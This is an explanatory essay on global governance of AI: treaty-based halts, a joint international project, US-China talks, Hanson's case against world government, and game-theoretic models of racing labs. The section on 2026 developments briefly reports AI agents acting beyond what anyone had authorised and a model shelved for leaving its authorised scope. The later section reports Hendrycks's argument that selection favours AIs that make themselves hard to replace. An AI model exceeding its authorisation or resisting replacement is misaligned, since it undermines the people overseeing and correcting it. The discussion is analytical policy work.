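# Could a world government steer AI development well, or would it cause the decay it is meant to prevent?

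## What a world government for AI could mean

A world government is a single body with final authority over all states and the power to enforce its decisions on them. None has ever existed. People have long debated the idea, mostly as a way to end war, and now also as a way to govern artificial intelligence (AI). Several companies, the leading ones in the United States and China, want to build AI systems that surpass people at every mental task. Some researchers and politicians think an international body should have binding power over those companies. This global AI authority might be a small inspectorate, or it might amount to a world government.

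The case for a world government starts from competition. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition between actors pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His historical example is the rise of agriculture, which nobody decided on for humanity. In AI, the corresponding fear is that developers will race, each giving up caution because the others might win. Assadi names three conditions that could in principle stop such pressures: a world government, strong coordination among many states, or technology that heavily favours defence over attack. So even someone who accepts his diagnosis has alternatives to a world government.

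The economist Robin Hanson of George Mason University has made the opposing case most fully. He thinks competition has kept societies working, and he worries about what would happen to a world that ended it.

### Six forms, from a hotline to a world state

People who call for "global governance of AI" can mean very different things. The table lists these from weakest to strongest.

| Form | What the body decides | What it leaves to others |
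|---|---|---|
| Information exchange | Which incidents and test results the parties report to each other | Everything else, including whether to act on a warning |
| Inspection under a treaty | Whether each party is keeping to a limit that all of them signed | The limit itself, which the parties negotiate, and all work inside it |
| Licensing | Who may train or release a powerful model, and after which tests | What to build, for whom and with whose money |
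| Cap or halt | How far anyone may push new models | The use of existing models and all work under the cap |
| Single international project | The design, goals and pace of the most powerful systems | Weaker systems and the ordinary business of government |
| World government | Anything it wants to decide | Whatever it delegates |

The arrangements further down the table have more power, but they do not always involve more planning. Coordination means that separate parties accept a common rule or limit and otherwise decide for themselves. Central planning means that one body decides what is developed, by whom and with which resources. A halt needs powerful enforcement, but it can still be a fairly pure case of coordination, because everyone knows the limit in advance and competes freely below it. A single international project could have no police and still be central planning, because its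 board picks one design where a dozen firms might have tried a dozen.

Licensing can be either a common rule or a form of planning. A licence that any firm gets by passing published tests is a common rule, but a licensor that also judges whether the world needs the product, or whether this firm is the right one to make it, is planning. Much of the disagreement over global authority depends on this difference, and it is seldom clear from a proposal's name which kind is meant.

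### A halt: the MIRI draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, holds that superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) would probably destroy humanity if anyone built it with present methods. Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues, all in MIRI's Technical Governance Team, drafted a treaty based on that assumption in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, but the MIRI plan describes in much more detail how such a treaty would work.

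Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of its Executive Council. A technical body under the council would coordinate the restrictions and verification. They keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly. They want every country to join eventually, because a partial halt would gain little time. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last around six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else did.

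The plan centers on a compute threshold, a legal limit on the amount of calculation used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, a single step of computer arithmetic.

- Above 10²⁴ operations, the agreement prohibits training.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval and accept monitoring.
- Below 10²², they need no permission.

These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴, so both would have been illegal, at roughly four and five times the training limit. To check compliance, the coalition would locate the world's AI chips through supply-chain records, power consumption, intelligence work, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

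The plan also restricts research, because a limit on calculation alone would not hold for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the calculation needed for a given capability to a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, and anyone could then train it without permission. A single invention can also bring a sudden jump in efficiency. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind current language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress. The coalition would forbid research that leads towards superintelligence or undermines the monitoring. It would interview researchers (Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills) and check that medium-sized training runs use only approved methods, possibly from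 a list. Narrow applications such as self-driving cars would stay legal.

The draft's research rules move it some way from coordination towards planning. A ceiling on training lets developers choose their own methods beneath it, whereas a list of approved methods gives that choice to an official. The enforcement clauses also make the coalition somewhat like a world government, though on one subject only, because they apply its rule to states that never signed. The coalition would begin with export controls and sanctions against such a state, and members could then escalate to other means of disrupting a project.

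Scher and colleagues acknowledge the agreement's drawbacks. It gives up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, might leak secrets through inspections, would cost industry and financial markets money, and creates tools that an authoritarian government could abuse. They compare this risk of abuse with the risk of not halting, in which case between one and ten people might control an obedient superintelligence. That worry is fair, but it fits awkwardly with the rest of their case, because it depends on an outcome they think less likely. They expect that a superintelligence built on the current path would probably obey nobody.

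The halt might last decades. Conditions for lifting it could include a track record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), controls against misuse, and a globally monitored development project. The details remain open, as does how anyone would overrule a council that was reluctant to end the halt. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not exist yet. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, then moving to stronger ones.

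### A joint project, and a world government that nobody planned

A single international project would build the most powerful AI systems itself. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has sketched how such a project might be run. It came to the subject by considering what happens to the rest of the world once somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at human level across all cognitive work. Its *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes one possibility, that the first project to succeed becomes a world government without anyone having intended it.

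If alignment is achievable, somebody has to choose what the AGI is aligned to. The obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the final say, including the power to amend any written constitution the AGI follows. Suppose there is then a large intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The project would soon have superintelligence while others did not. It might automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other militaries without bloodshed, and stop rivals from building superintelligence of their own. Unless other actors checked the project quickly, its board would decide what happens next for everyone, including whether to give up that power.

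Forethought sets out a condition for each step. The explosion has to be fast, last long enough, and happen inside the project without much help from outsiders. Nobody knows whether these conditions will hold, and Forethought claims only that present evidence cannot rule it out. The outcome also depends on who runs the project. A private company is the least likely candidate, because its own government has soldiers, can monitor the company and can seize it. A project run by one government faces a weaker check, because other countries could threaten war or withhold parts needed to make chips until they got access to the model. A consortium of governments might contain the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer strong states outside to object.

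Forethought nonetheless favours the consortium if this scenario is a real possibility. Bringing in several governments makes it harder for one of them to turn the project into an autocracy, but it also removes outsiders who could have stopped the project from ruling the world. Forethought is in effect accepting a somewhat higher chance of world government so that, if one does form, it is a better one.

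Under Forethought's proposal, a coalition of democracies would run the project, partly because the United States would be unlikely to accept a global vote. Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join. Votes would be weighted, because with one vote per country, around 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. The weights would also be fixed, so that a member could not take over by multiplying its population, which might become easy if digital people counted. Over time, fixed weights could end up far out of proportion to the real populations, a problem that Forethought mentions but does not solve. The arrangement would be explicitly temporary, with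 a set date for renegotiation, like that of the satellite consortium Intelsat. Countries outside the coalition would get large benefits and credible promises about their sovereignty, because a state that expects to lose its independence has a strong reason to steal the model or bomb the data centre.

Forethought says it holds these implications weakly, and it published the note as work in progress from a line of research it did not plan to continue. It argues that the scenario makes these features more desirable, but does not recommend them all things considered.

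Even so, free competition could itself lead to a global authority, although people usually present the two as alternatives. If the conditions in Forethought's note hold, competition between AI projects ends with one winner, which then governs the world. Countries that declined to design a world government would live under one designed by the winner. If the conditions fail and rivals catch up within months, countries can still choose between competition and a global authority.

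### What governments have set up

No existing arrangement comes close to those in the lower half of the table. The one that includes the two most important states is an information exchange. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. At their September summit in Washington, they added a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) and, for the Chinese side, Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Washington calls the arrangement the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while Beijing says it respects the American wording but still uses the term "artificial intelligence".

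The channel will need a lot of work before either government can use it to warn the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its big AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then, he said, have to agree on which of these are serious enough to share. He thinks one likely trigger for a warning is an autonomous AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest September results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries will allow.

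The first round of talks was due in November. Early that month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but this is best treated as unconfirmed, because other accounts are less encouraging. Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), while EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation that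 might constrain the technology. Global Times also reports that the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers three days before the meeting, and that Beijing objected.

Other arrangements for governing AI lack binding power, global reach or both. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lets the European Commission demand information from the makers of general-purpose models (models that serve many different tasks), evaluate the models and fine the makers. American and Chinese firms have to comply if they sell in Europe, but the Commission has no authority over what they build for other markets. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025, but neither can give orders. China would like the UN to have the central role, a position its foreign ministry repeated after the September summit, according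 to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In the United States, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord in September 2026 on internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

### The argument against a global authority

Hanson would say that governance has been moving to larger scales for centuries, and that we should ask where this leads before we get there. That would be his reply to anyone who thinks it premature to argue against world government when governments have got no further than a hotline. His argument is spread over several posts on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*. The numbered version here is reconstructed from four of them, and the links between the premises are not his.

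1. Societies stay healthy because their norms, laws and organisations compete, and those that fare badly disappear.
2. This selection has weakened.
3. A global authority would weaken it further, since no rival would stand outside.
4. The same would happen among AI firms and AI systems.
5. Collective votes on human flourishing cannot do the work that selection did.
6. So a world under a global authority would decay.

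Hanson's own word for "healthy" is "adaptive", in the biologist's sense that a society tends to survive and spread in its environment. A cruel society can outlast a kind one. The argument is therefore about whether a civilisation lasts, and someone who also cares about other things needs a further reason to put lasting first.

The first two premises have the clearest basis in Hanson's writing. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, he suggests that most societies were fairly adaptive until a few centuries ago, plausibly because governments were too incompetent to run much, which left most of life to competition. *A Governance Innovation Crisis* adds that such unguided evolution needs enough variety among cultures, enough pressure on them and suitable rates of change, and that the modern world falls far short on all of these. He calls the result cultural drift, in which shared norms keep changing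 without enough selection to remove the harmful changes.

Hanson is more careful about the global authority itself than the numbered version suggests. In *Will World Government Rot?*, he grants that larger-scale government can widen trade, deal with problems such as global warming and suppress war. He also lists familiar drawbacks, such as that rulers who face no outside competitor are freer to fight over spoils, silence dissent and entrench themselves. To these he adds "rot", or institutional decay, in which an organisation loses its ability to change and correct itself as it ages or grows. Software, legal codes and empires seem to decay in this way, while whole industries and ecosystems with many competitors seem to renew themselves. He leaves open whether a system of global governance would decay or renew itself.

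*Will World Government Rot?* comes closest to the premise about AI firms and AI systems, which none of the four posts states. In it, Hanson says that innovation in an industry drops sharply when very few firms dominate or when regulators coordinate intrusive rules worldwide, and he gives nuclear power as his example. Applying this to AI firms is a modest step, but applying it to AI systems, so that selection among many designs produces better ones, takes more argument. Users and buyers do some of that selecting, so the traits that spread may be whichever ones please or persuade people.

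The premise about votes is narrower than anything Hanson claims. He says in *A Governance Innovation Crisis* that a culture could also stay adaptive by deliberately pursuing a suitable goal if it had competent machinery of government, but that no such machinery has yet proved itself. He put four strategies to a poll and to eight AI language models, and both groups ranked deliberately pursuing a goal that goes along with adaptation above relying on tradition. This is very weak evidence about civilisations, but it does show which approach he leans towards. Hanson wants far more effort to go into finding better forms of government. His own candidate is futarchy, in which people vote on goals and use betting markets to choose the policies expected to reach them.

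This gives him a second fear, which conflicts with the first. In *Beware Competent World Govt* he writes that a world government of any existing type would probably not last long, because such governments become less competent and less accountable as they grow. He worries most about a competent one with the wrong goal, such as preserving itself as long as possible while keeping its residents content. It could suppress every rival while its population shrank comfortably towards extinction. So the conclusion that a global authority leads to decay holds only if the government is competent enough to survive but fails to notice what is going wrong, because it corrects itself poorly or has the wrong goal. Such a government may well be possible. But one that failed and broke up would let competition return, whatever damage the collapse did.

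Other critics of world government raise objections that don't depend on Hanson's argument about selection. The Cato Institute's *cosmopolitan case against world government* objects that people could no longer escape bad policies by moving elsewhere, that voters would understand even less of what their government does than they do now, and that a world government might become tyrannical.

The reconstructed argument also gives little indication of how much authority is too much. An incident hotline doesn't remove any competitors. A compute threshold ends rivalry over the size of training runs, but leaves countries as free as before to differ in their laws, schools and family life, which is where Hanson sees the drift. The argument applies to these limited forms only if they grow, or if agreement among officials does the same damage without formal authority. Hanson offers some support for both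 possibilities. He observes that functions of government have tended to move from local to national to global bodies, and that in fields such as medicine, finance and nuclear power, an international community of policy-makers already keeps national policies similar. If he is right about the second, the loss of variety he fears does not require a world government.

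## Where competition between AI developers does harm

Competition works well for the public when the firm that serves people best wins. The case for coordinating AI development centrally is that a firm that serves people less well can win instead. A developer that skimps on safety may beat a careful one and put everyone at risk. Over a longer period, companies and governments that depend on people may lose to others that depend on machines.

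### Two laboratories

Suppose two laboratories are racing to build the same powerful system, and each can be careful or fast. The winner gets a prize worth 10, but if either laboratory causes an accident, both lose 20. These numbers are invented.

| Choices | Chance of winning | Accident risk | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 50% each | 5% | 4 each |
| One fast, one careful | 90% for the fast one | 20% | 5 for the fast one, −3 for the careful one |
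| Both fast | 50% each | 35% | −2 each |

A laboratory's payoff is its chance of winning times 10, minus the accident risk times 20. When both laboratories are careful, each gets 5 − 1 = 4.

If its rival is careful, a laboratory raises its payoff from 4 to 5 by going fast. If its rival goes fast, the laboratory raises its payoff from −3 to −2 by going fast too. So going fast is better for the laboratory whatever its rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both go fast and get −2, when they could each have had 4 by being careful.

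A promise to be careful doesn't solve this, because each laboratory gains by breaking it. An authority can solve it by punishing speed, since any expected penalty above 1 makes caution the better choice for a laboratory, whether its rival is cautious or fast.

The result depends on how much an accident would hurt the developers. If it did 27 units of damage to each of them instead of 20, each would do better by being cautious whatever its rival did, and there would be no race to stop. The race therefore arises only if developers bear too little of the damage or underestimate it. Both seem plausible for AI, where most of the people at risk own no shares in the companies developing it.

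### More teams, and what they know about each other

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a more general version of this race, with any number of teams. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

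A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, while at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Teams' capabilities range up to a maximum μ, and the higher μ is, the more skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping all precautions adds only 1 to a team's score, which rarely changes the winner if μ is 10.

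In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose all n teams have settled on the same safety level s, and one considers cutting its level by a small amount ε.

- The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to an equally safe rival, so the gain is ε × s × e/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its own AI is now riskier by ε, so the loss is ε/n.

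Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at a safety level of s = μ/(e × n), where μ is the importance of skill, e is the enmity between teams and n is the number of teams. The probability of disaster is then 1 − μ/(e × n), or zero if μ is at least e × n. More teams and more enmity raise the risk, and a greater role for skill lowers it.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases in which teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks and strong ones have less need to. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader wins, but it cuts its precautions until the runner-up no longer gains by undercutting it. The leader's safety level is then its lead divided by e, so closer races are more dangerous. The table shows the probability of disaster that their formulas give for μ = 2.

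| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Five teams are more dangerous than two in every row. More teams lower the risk only when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, because the winner is then more likely to be one that did not need to take risks. The effect is small. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent.

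More surprisingly, the race in the model is always safest when no team knows where it stands. This counts against inspections or a hotline, which would give rivals that information. But the result probably depends on each team choosing its precautions only once, so that no team can watch a rival speed up and then respond.

### When firms would hold back anyway

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two competing firms that respond to each other. Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from a full stop to maximum speed, while safety research advances at a constant pace. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. If it goes further, a disaster can happen that would permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk stays the same or rises as the firm gets further ahead of safety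 research.

The firms can race, or they can hold the more advanced system at the safety line, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. They look for equilibria, patterns of behaviour from which neither firm gains by departing alone, and find three ranges:

- **Low risk:** racing is an equilibrium, and lasting joint restraint is not.
- **Intermediate risk:** both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- **High risk:** pacing is an equilibrium, and racing is not.

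The lower boundary is (1 − g)(α − β) and the upper one is (1 − g)α, where α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers that profit, and g is the speed of safety research as a share of the maximum speed of development. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Risk here means the constant rate of disaster that would hurt a racing firm as much as the changing risk it actually faces.

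In one example, the risk is 0.9, which is in the intermediate range. A leader slows down to let its rival catch up, but the rival never stops racing. The leader ends up with 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. That loss of about 1.5 per cent is enough to make racing the better response to a rival that races. If each had expected the other to hold back, both would have done so and been better off.

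Firms in this range need assurance about each other more than they need outside enforcement. They can sustain an agreement to hold back because each knows that if it broke the agreement, the other would race permanently. In the low range, no such agreement lasts, and only an outside enforcer could slow the firms down. Risk in that range is low only by the firms' measure, which counts nothing but their lost profits, and it could still be far too large for everyone else. The case for an authority with real power is strongest in the low range.

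*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the same three ranges in a simpler game, where a player is either always careful or never careful. Never being careful is the only equilibrium until the maximum disaster risk reaches about 52 per cent. Between there and about 92 per cent, both outcomes are possible, and above that, always being careful is the only equilibrium. These percentages depend on the game's payoffs, so they are little guide to the industry, but they show how much danger rivals may tolerate before they become careful on their own.

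Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder. A firm that races in private builds up a lead before its rival can react, so in part of the intermediate range, pacing lasts only if new models become visible soon after they are built. They suggest that evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay. Information about rivals therefore helps in their model but does harm in *Racing to the Precipice*. Real developers constantly watch each other's releases and revise their plans, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably more realistic on this point.

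### How much a common rule might gain

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, compares racing with a common rule during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan estimates that three racing laboratories would get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research speed, chosen to serve the laboratories' joint interests, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4.1 per cent.

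These are not forecasts. The 18 months, the 75 per cent and the number of laboratories come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan sets the value of safety research using another figure from that scenario, a risk of about 40 per cent if the government caps each company's risk. Gan assumes or fits most of the other inputs. The exercise can show which pressures matter inside such a scenario. Laboratories race partly because each bears only some of the danger it creates, and partly because arriving earlier wins customers from the others. Removing the contest for customers first closes over 90 per cent of the gap in catastrophe risk. Removing it second closes less, and the average over both orders is 65 per cent. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead, that average drops to 44 per cent.

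Partial measures work poorly in this calibration. If one laboratory adopts the coordinated pace alone, its rivals slow only partway to that pace. If every laboratory must spend a quarter of its computing power on safety but may still develop as fast as it likes, the risk falls from 75 to 53.6 per cent. Gan notes that the White House accord has the same gap, since it audits safety but does not limit speed.

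The value of delay largely depends on whether anyone uses the extra time well. Gan assumes that safety knowledge grows every month, even during a pause. Without that learning, a slower pace can mean more months of living with dangerous systems. A treaty that stopped progress on both capabilities and safety would lose most of the appeal of delay here.

In Gan's model, laboratories could also slow to the coordinated pace without a central authority. If every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the extra danger from its own research, so they would slow down voluntarily. Real open releases fall well short of this because they arrive late and laboratories keep some research private. Foreign rivals can also read them.

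### Losing influence without an accident

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people might lose control of their societies without any accident, while each AI system does what its owner asked. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they cannot function without people.

Businesses make what people want because people have money to spend, and people have that money mainly because businesses need their work. Consumer spending is about 70 per cent of US output, and about 60 per cent of output goes to labour. If AI does the work more cheaply, people will no longer have influence through their wages over what businesses make. Competition pushes firms to hand work to AI, since a company that keeps people in charge of every decision will be slower than one that doesn't.

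People might stay rich for a long time through investments or state payments, even as a growing share of the economy served AI operations. In the more extreme version, AI systems would use land, energy and raw materials more productively than people and so outbid them. Food and housing might then become unaffordable even while the economy grew quickly.

Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live off oil or similar revenue and so have less reason to listen to their citizens. AI companies' profits could put many more governments in that position. Human police and soldiers sometimes refuse orders, and automated police would remove that safeguard. A state that rejected these changes might fall behind rivals that accepted them.

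Culture has so far needed human hosts. A custom could harm its followers, but if it harmed a community badly enough, that community tended to lose out to others and the custom disappeared with it. Hanson values this kind of selection. AI systems can now produce and pass on ideas themselves, which weakens the link between an idea's success and its hosts' welfare. An early and fairly harmless example is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model.

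These systems may not correct each other. If wages collapse, the state can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then rely for their income on a state that no longer needed their taxes, so the economic remedy would create a political problem. The companies would meanwhile have more money for lobbying and advertising.

This argument rests more on mechanisms and historical comparisons than on any measured decline. Labour's share of US output has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, despite much automation. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines did narrow tasks and left people with the harder ones, whereas AI may do nearly all mental work. That is a good reason to doubt that the trend will continue, but it does not show how quickly or how far labour's share would fall.

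If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a country acting alone could keep people in important jobs and accept slower growth, but the strongest economies might then be the ones whose people had least influence. This is a strong argument for international coordination but a much weaker one for a world government, which could also live off AI revenue and use automated police, and would have no foreign rivals. Kulveit and colleagues ask for coordination and admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this loss of influence.

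### Selection among AI systems, and a way to stop it

Competition may also change the AI systems themselves. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that evolution tends to favour selfish species. Kulveit and colleagues summarise him as arguing that future AIs are likely to be among these species, and that humanity may go extinct as a result.

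This can happen without a system having selfish feelings, because developers and customers keep some systems, copy or imitate them, and abandon the rest. Any trait that helps a system get copied will spread, and making itself hard to replace could be such a trait. Like dog breeders, developers have a lot of control and can select for obedience. The worry is that they will not give up much profit for obedience if a rival's less obedient system earns more.

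The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that under some conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent evolution from eliminating what people care about. He calls a world with a single decision-maker at the top level a "singleton". The decision-maker could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI system. A singleton could forbid the forms of competition that reward harmful traits without ending all competition. In one of Bostrom's extreme cases, digital minds stop being conscious because consciousness doesn't help them compete economically.

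Assadi asks how likely it is that competition will settle such things before anyone can choose. The spread of farming shows how this can happen. Early farmers were less well nourished and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food per acre, so there were more of them. When the two fought over territory, the farmers tended to win. Hunter-gatherers could move away, die or take up farming. Over thousands of years, a way of life that many people would have rejected took over most of the world.

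Modern countries have many policies that seem to make them less competitive, such as restricting nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels. Assadi doubts that they will remain free to do this. Most people in rich countries live far above subsistence, but growth per person must eventually stop if resources are finite, and populations could then grow until people had little to spare. Technology also now changes too quickly for any set of institutions to drive out the others, but if progress slowed, one might have time to do so.

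He uses the argument to set a lower limit on the probability of such a future. If only a world government, strong coordination or a lasting advantage for defence could prevent it, the probability is at least the chance that all three are missing. Suppose someone gives a world government a 30 per cent chance, strong coordination a 40 per cent chance if there is no world government, and a lasting defensive advantage a 50 per cent chance if both are absent. The lower limit is then 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 21 per cent. This calculation leaves out futures in which humanity dies out or uncontrolled AI takes over first. To dismiss the danger, a person has to be very confident in at least one of the three ways of preventing it.

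Assadi is cautious about world government as a remedy, however. It could become a tyranny, with no society outside it to show that there was a better way to live, and it could also collapse. Even a million years of unity would be only a small part of the time the Earth has left to support life. He thinks coordination among many parties may be more promising, and it can work without a ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, drew lots for fishing spots, moved along one spot each day and monitored each other. Monitoring would be harder among AI laboratories, which can hide much of what they do, than it was among fishers who could see each other's boats.

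### What developers did in 2026

Anthropic's recent change of policy gives some evidence on whether a company can slow down alone. The company, which makes the Claude models, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February it dropped that pledge and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is close to the reasoning of the two laboratories.

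Fudenberg and Koh report that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement in July, *Pacing the Frontier*, urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing frontier development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for a slower pace so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced their support. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies' profits. That suspicion is reasonable, since a limit on new models would benefit whoever had the best existing one. But executives who disliked the race and felt unable to leave it would also ask for a common rule, so their support is consistent with either explanation.

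Some companies slowed down without a world government. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run until the end of the month, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026). It later shelved the public release of a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry needed no general slowdown, yet Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). During the year, AI agents at more than one company acted beyond what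 anyone had authorised.

These pauses are evidence against the claim that nobody can slow down alone. They also fit Fudenberg and Koh's finding that, when risk is high, a leader gains by holding back briefly even if its rival never does. A company whose own agents have just misbehaved has good reason to think its risk is high. But the training pauses lasted weeks, whereas the common rule in Gan's calibration adds more than four years. A firm's willingness to stop and fix a fault is weak evidence that it would give up its position for that long.

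### Liability, reputation and descendants

Courts and customers might restrain developers without any global authority. In the example of the two laboratories, suppose the law made a fast laboratory pay for a careful rival's losses in an accident. A laboratory that went fast against a careful rival would then get 1 instead of 5, which is less than the 4 it would get by being careful. Against a fast rival, it would get 1 after compensation if it were careful and −2 if it also went fast. Each laboratory would therefore do better by being careful whatever its rival did, so liability alone would end the race.

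Legal liability works only if a court can establish who caused the accident and the company can pay. Both may be realistic for a hacked hospital or a faulty product. But a company can't fully pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, and liability is useless if nobody survives to sue. Compulsory insurance would help with some of the cases in between.

Some models of the race include reputation. In *To regulate or not* (2019) and *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams share the market in proportion to their speed, but a team that ignores safety may be found out and lose its customers. If one of two teams is careful and the other doubles its speed by ignoring safety, the reckless team would get two thirds of the market if nobody found out, compared with half if it were careful too. A 25 per cent chance of discovery would cancel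 that advantage, leaving aside the cost of the precautions. A 50 per cent chance would be enough even if the reckless team were vastly faster.

Those figures are encouraging for ordinary products, but they cover only the income that teams earn before the race ends. A developer that expects the result of the race to decide everything may accept some lost sales until then. Customers also have to learn what happened inside the company, so outside evaluators and disclosure rules are still needed.

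Hanson objects more generally that most of these risks come with any descendants, not just AI. Later generations have always replaced earlier ones and held values their ancestors would have disliked. Someone who wants a global authority to prevent this in AI would seem to need one for human culture as well.

The objection has some force against the slower dangers, where much of the fear is that the future will belong to somebody else. But human descendants still need food and housing, so an economy or state that depends on them has to keep serving some human needs. AI successors might remove that limit. The objection barely applies to the race between laboratories, because a disaster caused by a rushed system would harm people who are alive now, whatever they think about their descendants.

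## How selection among societies works, and what a single authority would remove

Hanson's case against a global authority depends on an account of how societies improve without anyone planning it. Researchers call this process cultural evolution.

In a hypothetical valley, some farming villages store enough grain for one bad harvest and others store enough for two. Children copy their parents and newcomers copy their neighbours, so each village's habit lasts. Then two harvests fail in a row. Families in the villages that stored less starve or leave, and many of the survivors join a village that stored more or copy it. A generation later, most people in the valley store enough for two bad harvests, although perhaps nobody compared the two policies.

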